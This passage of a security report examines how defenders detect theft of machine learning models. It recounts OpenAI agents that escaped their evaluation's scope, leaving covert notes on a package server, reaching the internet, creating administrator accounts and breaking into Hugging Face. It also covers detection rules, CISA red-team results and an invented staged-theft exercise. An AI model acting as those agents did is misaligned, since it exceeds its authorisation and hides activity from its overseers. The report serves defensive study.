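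Elastic recommends using these traits to support other evidence, not as alerts by themselves. Once an analyst has found an intruder, they help her judge whether it is automated. If it is, she can expect it to work through the night and try another route within seconds of losing one. The absence of these traits is weak evidence of a human, because better-organised agents might share their results and repeat less.

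The quality of the tools is also a poor guide to the intruder's skill. On the same day, the agents produced sound encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. An analyst who found only the credential stealer might have assumed the intruder was a beginner and closed the case.

The agents showed some restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, thought they were mapping what they could do, not "trying to break things". According to Hatagale, the agents sent every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which checks whether the request would succeed without carrying it out. Administrators use dry runs to test their scripts, but a program that processes datasets has little need to check whether it could delete a network.

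All this activity gives defenders more chances to detect an intruder. The SANS Institute says that none of the early probes was enough to trigger an alert on its own. It recommends planting more decoys because agents cannot easily tell false credentials from real ones. In Tarnside's data lake, an automated intruder that opened 100 of the 200 tables would have a 94% chance of opening a decoy, compared with 35% for the thief who sampled 20.

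### What OpenAI had noticed

OpenAI published its incident report on 26 August. Its staff had seen related activity well before the agents reached Hugging Face, and the company had investigated two alerts.

The activity began in May during training, when agents that couldn't complete their tasks started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and also agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

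On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced it to an evaluation of hacking skills and found that the agents were also using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The responders had correctly traced the activity to an approved hacking test. Such tests are supposed to look like attacks, so knowing the source made the activity seem harmless. But OpenAI had approved attacks on the test's targets, not on the server that supplied its packages. An analyst who traces suspicious activity to a red team or a test still has to check whether it touched only the systems the test allowed.

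The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents overloaded the package server. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the message board or its significance. The agents built another message board on 8 July.

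OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

OpenAI had people investigating both the alert on Saturday 27 June and the one on Sunday 5 July, so weekend cover alone would not have been enough. The first responders also needed to know what the test allowed and have the authority to stop it, and somebody had to connect their findings with what another team had seen in May. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

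### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) instead dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure, which were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. On Sunday 19 July, its monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests from accounts belonging to the package server. Responders then found a user account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials.

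On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It had also come across the same outside storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

The matching credentials alone would have left some doubt, because two unrelated thieves can hold the same leaked key and the agents had found some of their credentials in public places. Two unrelated thieves would be much less likely to also use the same storage account and the same company's server.

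| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | | Responders investigate a port sweep and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | | Responders find the package server compromised and take it offline |
| 11 July | Agents enter; software probably links the signals | |
| 13 July | The security team cuts network access | |
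| 16–17 July | Publishes its first disclosure | Asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert leads to the outside storage account |
| 20 July | Recognises the credentials, account and server name | Realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Discloses its part in public |

A week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of its source. Hugging Face's first disclosure described the attack in general terms and gave no account names or addresses that another company could search for in its own logs. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found the server's name. An investigator who finds a customer's server in the records of an attack has good reason to call that customer at once, even if she assumes a criminal has taken over the server.

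On 20 July OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on the package server. If those accounts had existed for more than a few hours, a hunter with no knowledge of AI agents could have found them by comparing the server's administrators with a list of approved ones. The alert on 5 July had already revealed one unauthorised account.

### Elastic's mapping of the attack

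After the two companies published their first accounts, Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to more than 40 detection rules it already offered.

| Stage | Existing rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset worker runs the agents' commands | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server | A server program starts another program that it doesn't normally need |
| The agents collect credentials | Environment Variable Secret Collection | A program searches the machine's settings for secrets |
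| They use the credentials in a cluster | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | One account reads many stored secrets in a short time |
| They use the credentials in the cloud | AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses | One temporary credential appears in several places |
| They send out data or fetch commands | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service | A program looks up the address of a file-sharing service |

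Elastic's main advice is to watch for outcomes. An automated intruder can try hundreds of ways to run a command, and a rule written for one of them may miss the next. But to get further, it has to obtain credentials, use them and communicate with outside systems. Elastic recommends alerts for these events even when they come from an approved AI agent or dataset program, because a company that exempts everything an approved program does would also exempt an intruder who has taken over that program.

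As with a password found in a notebook, it is probably easier to detect an intruder using these credentials than collecting them, because collection may leave a trace only on a worker the intruder controls.

The mapping is a useful list of rules to consider, but it does not prove that they would have caught the agents, and Elastic does not claim complete coverage. Elastic also used invented data, based on public reports, to show how its software could group the alerts into one attack, but this did not test whether the rules would have produced those alerts. At Hugging Face, each rule would have needed the right records from the right machines, and Elastic did not replay the company's internal records.

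Elastic also knew the attacker's route before it chose the rules. With a large catalogue of rules, an analyst can find a plausible match for almost any known intrusion. To show that the rules work, someone would have to choose them first, then count what they catch and how often they raise false alarms, for example by replaying the attack among normal activity.

The mapping also has a likely gap at the start of the intrusion. The first dataset made a worker read local files and return them without starting another program. A rule that alerts when a worker starts an unexpected program would not have fired while the agents collected their first production credentials. The rules for credential use might have detected the next step if the company had turned on the logs that those rules search.

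More detection rules would not have fixed the fault Hatagale describes either, because Hugging Face's software had already detected the attack. Another alert with the same low priority would have joined the first in the queue.

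## Testing whether defenders would notice a theft

Hugging Face seems to have learned only from a real intrusion that one of its alerts could go unanswered over a weekend. A company can look for such faults in advance by staging a theft of something worthless and timing its defenders' response. A staged theft takes planning and can disrupt work, so companies also use simpler tests that check only part of the defence.

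### Five kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Staff talk through an invented theft | Who decides, who calls whom, and which jobs nobody owns | Whether any log or alert works |
| Replay of recorded logs | Analysts run detection rules over old records | Whether a rule matches a known attack, and how many false alarms normal work causes | Whether live records arrive, or anyone reads the alert |
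| Single-technique test | A tester performs one action, such as reading a marked file from outside the network | Whether that action leaves a record and raises an alert today | Whether analysts would connect it with the rest of a theft |
| Purple-team exercise | Red and blue teams go through a theft together and check each step | Which steps lack records or rules, and whether a repair works | How fast staff would respond without warning |
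| Unannounced red-team operation | Testers act as intruders, and only a few people know | Whether the defenders notice and act in time | How they would do against a different route |

Tarnside might start its tabletop discussion with a call from a journalist who says a stranger has offered them the fraud model. The staff would soon have to decide who may switch off the serving endpoint's key, since doing so could stop every card payment. It is better to have that argument before a theft. But if somebody says that the security operations centre would check who had read the file, nobody in the room can tell whether the log exists. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic exercises because checklists and response plans alone don't expose such blind spots.

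A single-technique test takes minutes, so Tarnside could run one automatically every Monday and find out if someone had turned off a rule that worked in March.

A purple-team exercise probably suits a company that has never tested its machine learning environment. Sumo Logic, which sells log analysis software, gives the example of an organisation that believes its SIEM receives the records it needs from its Azure services. The team picks techniques from past incidents and threat reports, then uses the exercise to test that belief, find gaps and write rules. A SANS presentation describes a repeatable framework for such exercises on Azure, including what to record about each technique.

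If nobody notices an unannounced operation, the company knows that detection failed but not why. It needs to review the operation with the testers to find out whether a log was missing, a rule didn't match or an alert went unread.

### What CISA's red teams got away with

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) red team tests government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, and the agency occasionally publishes the results. The published tests cover office networks, servers and cloud accounts, not machine learning environments. But a thief at Tarnside would depend on many of the same weaknesses, such as stolen service identities and crowded alert queues.

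In August 2026 CISA compared a water utility and a government organisation that it had tested at the same time. The red team used nearly identical methods on both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility's analysts isolated the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the red team read the security staff's email and learned that analysts had received low- and medium-priority alerts but hadn't acted on them, because thousands of false alarms, some with higher priority, obscured the real ones.

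IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that the government organisation had several security operations centres whose staff couldn't see one another's screens. In one case, analysts closed an alert as a false alarm because they couldn't find out who owned the server or what it did. Tarnside's analysts could easily do the same with an alert about a training machine that only the data platform group understands.

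The water utility did less well after the first break-in. The utility's contacts for the test gave the red team a machine with the access it would have had if the defenders had missed the break-in. From there, the team used a password it found in a configuration file to take over the utility's Windows domain, the system that controls logins across its network. The defenders noticed the team again only when it reached a machine that led towards the equipment network. Starks's headline says the utility passed, while Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, stresses that both organisations lost control of their domains. Both are accurate, because the times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes measure only the response to the first break-in.

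Neither organisation had a process for revoking stolen access tokens, and neither applied Microsoft's Conditional Access, which can restrict where a stolen key works, to its service identities. IntelFusions reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use Conditional Access for service identities.

An earlier report, CISA (2023), contains a scoring sheet that other companies could copy. The red team carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response. For each one, CISA listed the tools that should have detected it, what the defenders should have done, and what they did. The defenders did not react to ten of the actions. In one of those ten, the team sent out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data, 25 times the size of Tarnside's fraud model.

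The same organisation was hard to break into. The red team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, and couldn't crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts it tried. Evidently a company with strong defences against break-ins can still fail to notice an intruder who gets in.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports on a later test with much the same list of actions.

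| Red-team action | Reaction in the 2023 report | Reaction in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sends out 1 gigabyte of mock data | None | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt; the second succeeded, and defenders cut off the machine hours later |
| Creates a new domain administrator | None | None at first, because someone had disabled the alert |
| Makes a domain controller, which handles logins, contact an outside machine | None | None |
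| Puts a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
| Simulates ransomware on several workstations | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

The disabled alert is a good argument for testing, because anyone who read the organisation's list of detection rules would have concluded that it could detect a new administrator. After the red team and its contacts discovered the lapse, the organisation turned the alert on. The team then repeated the action, and the alert appeared. The delayed response to the mock data is a different kind of failure, because the defenders acted, but only after the data had gone.

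A CISA red team also spent five months inside the network of a large federal civilian organisation in 2023 before telling the organisation's security operations centre. At that point the centre didn't appear to be investigating, and it didn't know that system administrators had spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour. A bug in one of the red team's programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the organisation's tools didn't class it as unusual.

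CISA traced the failure partly to the organisation keeping some logs for only 60 to 90 days and moving others into storage where nobody analysed them. Its defenders also didn't monitor lookups of internet addresses because they believed their parent organisation did. Tarnside could end up without read logs in a similar way if its data platform group and security operations centre each rely on the other to keep them.

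These five organisations are too few to estimate a failure rate for companies in general. Most of them also asked for the test, so they may take security more seriously than other companies, or may have had particular reasons to worry.

### Exercises aimed at machine learning systems

Published red-team work on machine learning tends to describe what the testers could take but seldom how long the defenders needed to notice. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes an exercise against an internal Microsoft web portal where staff requested computing resources. A model behind the portal chose the physical machine for each new container or virtual machine.

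Microsoft's red team started with valid credentials, assuming that an attacker could get some. The team found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the system that collected it, which was enough to build its own version of the model without the original model file. An exercise at Tarnside that watched only the artefact store would miss this kind of theft, so the exercise should also include the training data.

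Hawkins and Thompson say it is critical for companies to simulate attacks on machine learning platforms and build detections for them. Testers can follow the attack routes in their study and in the later one by Hawkins. However, no public report seems to measure how quickly a security operations centre noticed someone copying a model when it had not been warned of the test.

MITRE's work on emulation, which means rehearsing attackers' known behaviour, began with a different threat. Its first scenarios included prompt injection against companies' chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the project had produced guidance, best practices and a structure for playbooks, which set out the steps of an attack for testers to follow. The supporting code uses Ansible, a program that runs written instructions on other machines, and lets testers choose which language model to attack.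 MITRE planned to publish the code through ATLAS and add plugins to Caldera, its software for automating attack steps.

Cunningham and Dotter don't mention a scenario for stealing a model file. A prompt injection exercise mainly tests the records and filters around a chatbot, so a company could do well in it even if read logging was turned off for its artefact store. Tarnside's fraud scorer doesn't take prompts. For now, the company would have to write its own theft scenario, though Caldera could run it later if somebody built the plugin.

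ATLAS's case studies are a good source of scenarios. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes ShadowRay, in which unknown attackers submitted jobs to unprotected Ray clusters over seven months, stealing sensitive information and mining cryptocurrency. Security scans didn't cover the missing authorisation check because people disagreed over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Tarnside could turn this case into a test by having someone submit a harmless, unapproved training job and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

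The same release of ATLAS added logging of access to models, artefacts and inference services to its list of protections. Without those logs, Tarnside would learn little from a theft exercise except that they are missing.

### Staging a theft at Tarnside

Suppose Tarnside wants to know whether its defenders would stop an intruder who has a stolen service key from copying the fraud model and the purchase history. It plans an unannounced exercise for a Thursday evening and a purple-team session the following week to fix whatever goes wrong.

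The data scientists train a model on invented purchases and put it in the artefact store beside the real models, with an entry in the registry. The file is 40 megabytes, like the real fraud model, and uses a format that can't run code when a program loads it. They put a random string in its description and keep its hash, so anyone at Tarnside who finds a copy can recognise it. They also place a 20-gigabyte table of invented purchases in the data lake. They generate the purchases from scratch, because someone might still recognise a real customer in an altered record.

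The model and table need the same logging and detection rules as the files around them. They can't be decoys that raise an alert whenever they are read, because the exercise would then test that alert instead of the rules that protect the real files.

The red team receives a test account like a data scientist's and a key for a new service identity. The identity can list the registry's entries but open only the two targets. This keeps customers' records safe, but it also prevents the exercise from testing whether the real service identities have overly broad permissions. The detection rules have to treat the new identity the same way they treat the training jobs' identity.

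The heads of security and the data platform group sign a written authorisation before the test starts. It lists the testers, the dates, the accounts and systems they may use, and the outside storage account that will receive the copies. It forbids the testers to open customer records, change real models, touch the payment application or turn off logging. Tarnside checks whether its cloud provider has rules about such tests. Two people, whom CISA would call trusted agents, know about the exercise and stay reachable throughout.

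The testers stop immediately if:

- they open a real customer record or reach a system outside the authorisation
- payment scoring slows down or fails
- a copy goes anywhere except the agreed storage account
- an analyst is about to do something that would harm customers, such as switching off the endpoint's key
- anyone finds signs of a real intruder

A real intruder can turn up during a test. In the federal assessment, CISA found that an unknown third party had also exploited the software flaw that gave its red team initial access. So when Tarnside's analysts report something suspicious, the two informed people should compare it with the testers' actions before telling anyone it is only an exercise.

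The red team keeps a timed log of every action, including failed attempts. Each entry gives the time to the second, the account, the source address, the system, the file and the log record that the action should leave. The team's clocks have to match the log servers' clocks, because a two-minute error could make an alert seem to come before the action that caused it. The team leaves Tarnside's logs intact, as CISA's red team did in the federal assessment, so that the defenders can later investigate the whole theft.

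Afterwards, someone from neither team compares the testers' log with Tarnside's records. For each action, this scorer checks whether a record reached the SIEM, whether an alert went off, whether a person investigated it as part of a possible intrusion, and when the testers lost access. CISA had no neutral scorers in the test it published in 2024, and its red team couldn't see all of the organisation's responses.

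### Was the response fast enough?

Time to detect runs from the testers' first action until a person recognises a probable intrusion. An unread alert doesn't stop this clock. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the last stolen credential no longer works. Time to exfiltrate runs from the first action until a complete copy is outside the company. The defenders stop the theft only if

time to detect + time to contain < time to exfiltrate.

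A partial copy of a customer table is still useful to a thief, so the scorer should also record how much data was taken before access ended.

The invented run below has eight actions.

| Time | Red-team action | In the SIEM | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Signs in to the data scientist's test account from an unfamiliar address | Yes | 18:04, low priority |
| 18:08 | Opens a shared notebook containing the planted service key | Yes | None |
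| 18:15 | Uses the key from outside Tarnside's network | Yes | 18:17, medium priority |
| 18:20 | Lists the models in the registry | Yes | None |
| 18:25 | Reads the first rows of the invented table | Yes | None |
| 18:30 | Copies the marked model in under two seconds | Yes | 18:31, high priority |
| 18:32 | Starts copying the invented table, which takes 13 minutes | Yes | 18:50, medium priority |
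| 18:55 | Tries to add a second key to the service identity, but the platform refuses | Yes | None |

An analyst who had been busy with another case opened the high-priority alert at 19:25. By 19:40 she had connected it with the sign-in and the use of the key, and concluded there was an intruder. She disabled the data scientist's account at 19:50. Nobody on duty in the security operations centre could revoke the service key, so it kept working until the data platform group revoked it at 20:10.

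| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions recorded | 8 of 8 |
| Actions that raised an alert | 4 of 8 |
| Actions investigated by 20:10 | 3 of 8 |
| Time to detect | 100 minutes |
| Time to contain | 30 minutes |
| Time to exfiltrate | 30 minutes for the model, 45 for the table |
| Thefts stopped | 0 of 2 |

Tarnside needed 130 minutes but had at most 45. If it reported only what share of the actions it recorded and what share raised alerts, its managers might think the exercise had gone fairly well.

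Reading the alerts sooner would not have prevented the theft of the model. If an analyst had recognised the intrusion at 18:04 and containment had still taken 30 minutes, the key would have worked until 18:34. The intruder would have finished taking the model at 18:30, and would also have taken about 3 gigabytes of the table before the key stopped working. Tarnside therefore also has to contain intrusions faster, for instance by letting the analyst on duty revoke service keys.

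An automatic rule could suspend any training key used from an unapproved network. It would have acted at about 18:17 and saved both targets. It would also have blocked the contractor who had an innocent reason for keeping a training key on his laptop, and it might stop a night's training after someone moved a job to another cloud region. Tarnside could probably accept those interruptions, but not an automatic rule that might cut off card payments.

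A single alert at 18:17, followed by containment within 13 minutes, would have been enough, so the defenders don't need an alert for every action. Writing four more rules could raise the score from 4 of 8 to 8 of 8, but it would do little good if the new alerts joined the same queue. The scorer should also count the unrelated alerts from that evening. If there were 60, analysts had to find the exercise's 4 alerts among 64.

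The result also depended on the pace the testers chose. If they had waited until Friday to copy anything, the defenders would have passed with the same 130 minutes. Tarnside should report that figure and compare it with the time several possible thefts would take. 130 minutes is short enough to interrupt a 31-hour transfer of a large language model, but too long to stop an intruder who copies a small model within two hours.

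If Tarnside repeats the exercise, it should include missed thefts in its averages. Suppose analysts notice three thefts after 10, 20 and 30 minutes and never notice a fourth. The three recorded times average 20 minutes, which hides the miss. If the scorer ranks the missed theft as the slowest, the median of all four is 25 minutes. The report should state the miss separately.

### What ten detections in a row can show

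Suppose Tarnside repairs these faults, stages ten more thefts and detects all ten. If the defenders miss a share p of such thefts and the trials are independent, the chance of ten detections in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Defenders who miss about a quarter of thefts would still detect all ten thefts in about one of every 20 ten-theft tests. Detecting all ten therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

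| Independent trials, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the defenders miss one theft in ten, the upper limit rises to about 39%.

Tarnside is unlikely to stage 59 unannounced thefts. It could automate 59 single-technique tests in an afternoon, but if each test reads the same file with the same account, the same rule will match every time, which is much closer to one trial than to 59. The tests become more informative if the testers vary the account, the route, the hour and the analysts on duty. Tarnside can infer very little about Saturday night from ten successes on Tuesday afternoons. The water utility's response times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes don't come from three independent trials either, because all three workstations were part of one phishing campaign.

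Even a large set of trials describes only the system as it was during the tests. If Tarnside moves its models to a new storage area without turning on read logging there, the old results no longer apply.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

A detection rule may match the testers' tool but miss the same theft done another way. In CISA's federal assessment, the defenders found one of the red team's programs and wrote rules that detected several similar ones, but none that belonged to the other six control systems the team was using. The defenders were used to an internal red team with particular habits, and a new team with different habits got past nearly all their rules. A search of Tarnside's MLflow logs for the name "mlokit" would have the same weakness.

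Testers can reduce this problem by copying the marked model in several ways and hiding at least one of those methods from the people who write the detection rules. CISA did something similar when it began working openly with the federal organisation's defenders. It withheld file names, machine names and internet addresses, so the defenders had to write rules that detected behaviour. Those rules uncovered techniques the defenders hadn't known about.

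The testers can still try only the methods they think of. This matters less for file theft than for malicious programs, because a thief who copies a model from the artefact store has to read the file there, whatever the program. A detection rule based on who reads released models therefore depends much less on the thief's tool than a rule based on a program's name.

Another objection is that defenders do better when they expect an attack. In the test CISA published in 2024, the defenders detected much of the red team's activity on Linux machines only after CISA had formally notified them of the flaw it had used to get in. They began hunting, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks removed the team from all but four machines. The same people did far better with the same tools once they had a lead, but that lead was a specific flaw, so the improvement doesn't show how much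 a general warning would help.

Warning staff about a test changes their behaviour much more than it changes what is logged. If the artefact store's read log is off, even an analyst who is expecting a test won't find a record of the reads. Tarnside can therefore rely on a purple-team exercise to find missing logs and rules, and measure response times only in unannounced tests. It could also tell staff that a test will happen some time in the next six months, since few people can stay unusually alert for that long.

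Frequent testing can cause the opposite error, because analysts who have investigated five staged thefts may assume that the sixth is staged too. OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue in June 2026 after tracing suspicious activity to an approved hacking test. Tarnside's analysts should treat every theft as real until one of the two informed people has matched it to the testers' log.

Vendors' demonstrations have a different weakness. When they use invented data, they can't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because whoever invents the data decides how clearly the attack stands out and how much ordinary work surrounds it. Elastic, for example, replayed the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data. It had good reason to, because victims seldom publish complete logs, which may contain credentials and customers' details. Such a demonstration can still show an analyst how the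 software would present a complicated attack.

Tarnside could set a harder test by leaving the records of its own staged theft in a month of normal logs and asking the vendor to find the theft without knowing the date or the accounts. The scorer would count how many of the eight actions the software found and how many ordinary jobs it flagged. Tarnside would still need a live test to learn whether records arrive on time and whether anyone answers an alert at night. The vendor should sign a confidentiality agreement before it receives the logs, because they will contain the names of Tarnside's staff, tables and models.

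## How ready defenders are

Tarnside's exercise shows how one company did on one evening. The evidence on defenders in general is mostly surveys and published detection rules. It has to be judged against a definition of detection readiness, which is the demonstrated ability to record, notice and stop a given kind of theft in time. Readiness depends on six links, and a company missing any one of them can still lose its model.

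| Link | Question for Tarnside | How it failed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the asset exists | Does anyone have a list of every copy of the fraud model? | Analysts at a government organisation closed an alert because they couldn't find out what the server did |
| It records who uses the asset | Does a read log cover this copy? | A federal organisation kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days |
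| It has a rule or a regular hunt | Would any search match the theft? | Google logged Ding's uploads, but they set off no alarm |
| Someone looks at the results | Who reads them on a Saturday night? | Hugging Face's software didn't page the on-call staff |
| Someone has tested the search | When did a staged theft last set it off? | An organisation's alert for new administrators turned out to be disabled |
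| A responder can act in time | Can the analyst on duty revoke the key? | Defenders cut off a machine hours after the mock data had left |

Testing differs from the other links because an untested rule may still work. The company just doesn't know whether it will. The other five all have to work during the theft. If each works in 90% of thefts and they fail independently, the company stops

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

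of them. If four links never fail and the fifth works in only 10% of thefts, the company stops 10%, and spending more on the four good ones won't help.

Defenders can also be ready for one kind of theft, or for theft of one copy of a model, but not for others. Suppose a Tarnside engineer exports the fraud model to a temporary storage area for a load test and forgets about it. The original is protected by a read log, a tested detection rule and an analyst who can revoke keys, but the copy has none of these, even though stealing it would give a thief the same 40-megabyte model.

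### Inventories and logs

For Azure ML, Hawkins and Thompson relay the advice to keep an inventory of models, workspaces, pipelines, endpoints and datasets, and to identify which depend on outside suppliers. Tarnside's model registry provides part of this inventory, but it lists only what the data scientists chose to enter, so it would not include the engineer's export.

The closest survey figures are about other equipment. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) draws on a survey of 444 security staff and a separate one of 69 senior executives. Only 45% of security operations centres fully or partly monitored "nontraditional" assets, such as industrial control systems and connected devices. Like these assets, machine learning platforms are usually run by another department, but the figure doesn't measure how many centres monitor them. Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders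 Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge* reports that 24% of the executives, or about 17 people, named a lack of enterprise-wide visibility as their biggest barrier.

The evidence on logs is better. Muncaster (2026), in *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find*, reports a survey of 500 practitioners and leaders on four continents. Half named data quality or quantity as their biggest obstacle to hunting, up from 41% in 2025 and 34% in 2023. A shortage of skilled staff, the main obstacle a year earlier, came second at 45%.

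"Data quality or quantity" covers different problems, though. The SANS report attributes the problem to data arriving faster than anyone can put it into common formats. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem*, writes that the gaps respondents mention most often are in cloud logging and identity records. Organising logs helps a company that has too many incompatible ones, but a company with no record of file reads needs to collect more data. Tarnside had a formatting problem because its registry listed models by version and its storage log listed them by path. If it had not kept a storage log, it would have had nothing to match against the registry.

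SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey* (2025) found that 39% of respondents considered cloud infrastructure the hardest environment to hunt in, more than named any other. Since companies build many of their models in the cloud, this is probably the most relevant of the general figures. But it shows only how environments rank by difficulty, not why. A hunter might find the cloud hard because the read logs are turned off, or because she learned to hunt on office networks.

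### Which thefts the published rules cover

In a January 2025 white paper, Hawkins and Thompson noted the lack of public detection rules for machine learning platforms and offered guidance on detecting five activities: looking through datasets, looking through models, copying datasets, copying models, and poisoning datasets. Their list of detections to build for Azure ML, summarised from another guide, includes theft of training data and unusual requests to a published model, but not downloads of the model file.

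Other searches have been published since then, but several monitor how people use language models and would not detect someone copying a file.

| Published search | What it finds | Does it cover copied files? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins's SageMaker query | One identity looking up models and reading stored files | Yes |
| Hawkins's three MLflow searches | MLOKit's name, registry searches and artefact downloads | Yes |
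| Elastic's Azure OpenAI rule | Repeated fetching of access keys, or very long responses | No |
| Elastic's Bedrock rule | At least 500 calls to one model by one identity | No |
| Two hunts by Raae_ and Chavarria | Use of language models at odd hours or at a machine's pace | No |
| A third hunt by Raae_ and Chavarria | Sensitive files handled close to a visit to an AI website | Partly, on staff computers |

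All four searches written specifically for stolen model files come from Hawkins. General rules can also help, and Elastic found that more than 40 of its own matched stages of the Hugging Face intrusion. Counting rules by title is a poor way to measure coverage, because the only rule here with "Model Theft" in its name, Elastic's Azure OpenAI rule, can't detect model theft.

The third Microsoft hunt comes closest to an ordinary search for stolen data. It looks for employees whose browser or Office program connected to a site such as ChatGPT or Claude within four hours of their copying, creating, changing or renaming a sensitive file on the same computer. A file counts as sensitive if it has a confidentiality label or its name or folder contains a word such as "payroll", "secret" or "finance". Raae_ and Chavarria say the leading exfiltration route today is Office programs sending data to AI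 services, but they give no figures.

The query would miss Tarnside's fraud model unless someone had labelled it or put it in a suitably named folder. It also counts connections without measuring how much data left. Its list of AI sites includes Hugging Face, so it would match a data scientist who browses there for a public model and then edits a labelled spreadsheet.

The query's timing check can also miss uploads. For each person and computer, it compares only the latest visit to an AI site with the latest sensitive file event. Someone who uploads the payroll on Monday and edits another labelled file on Friday won't match, because the visit and the edit are four days apart. Raae_ and Chavarria recommend running the query on a schedule, which would mostly fix this if each run covered only a few hours.

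Writing good detection rules is a specialized job. *The State of Detection Engineering 2026* (Williams, 2026) surveyed 307 practitioners in more than ten industries. SANS carried out the survey in partnership with Anvilogic, which sells detection software. Anvilogic's report on the same survey, *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (2026), concludes that gaps in skills, tools and the use of AI make it hard for detection teams to keep up with attackers. The conclusion is plausible, but Anvilogic has a commercial interest in it.

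### Time to look, and proof that looking works

Security teams spend most of their time sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, which leaves little time for hunting, according to *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026). Hunting is especially important because thefts through valid accounts may never raise an alert.

Software hasn't solved the problem yet. SANS Institute found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The workflow matters because alerts can go unanswered, as one did at Hugging Face.

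Hunting has become less formal. According to Muncaster, 37% of programmes follow a formally defined method, down from 51% in 2024, and 39% improvise. With 500 respondents, the gap between 37% and 39% could easily be chance. The fall from 51% is less likely to be chance, though different people may have answered each year. Josh Lemon, who wrote the SANS report, thinks the likely cause is that short-staffed teams run whatever hunt the available analyst can manage.

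Companies have also brought more of their hunting in-house. In its 2025 survey, the SANS Institute found that 58% did all of their hunting themselves and 30% outsourced all of it, down from 37% a year earlier. This may help in machine learning environments, because an outside hunter is less likely to know that a scheduled job routinely opens hundreds of model files.

Only 40% of hunting programmes formally measure whether their hunts work, down from 51% in 2025 and 64% in 2024. The share that know whether they would detect a theft is probably smaller still, because a team can measure its work by counting the hunts it finished or the rules it wrote, without ever simulating a theft.

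Reported benefits have fallen as well. Pogorelec writes that 11% of respondents credit hunting with improving their security by at least half over the past year, down from 47% in 2022. Hunting may have become less useful, respondents may have become more honest, or teams that stopped measuring results may have stopped noticing them. Lemon favours the last explanation. Both figures may mean little, because "improved by half" has no obvious unit.

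Multiplying such percentages doesn't give the share of companies with a complete chain, because the links don't fail independently. If 37% of programmes have a formal method and 40% measure their results, the share doing both could be anything from zero to 37%. A company that does one probably does the other, so the share is likely to be well above the 15% that multiplication gives.

Ransomware led the survey's list of what hunters find most often, at 55%, followed by business email compromise at 43%, and nation states and insiders at 26% each. These categories describe attackers and schemes rather than what was stolen, so a copied model could fall under any of them.

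The organizations running these surveys have an interest in the results. *SANS 2026 Threat Hunting Survey* (2026), from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes the survey as vendor-neutral and thanks a sponsor. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. It concludes that heavy spending on staff, tools and AI hasn't made companies more confident in their ability to detect threats, but confidence is a poor measure of readiness.

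### Breaches that targeted AI systems

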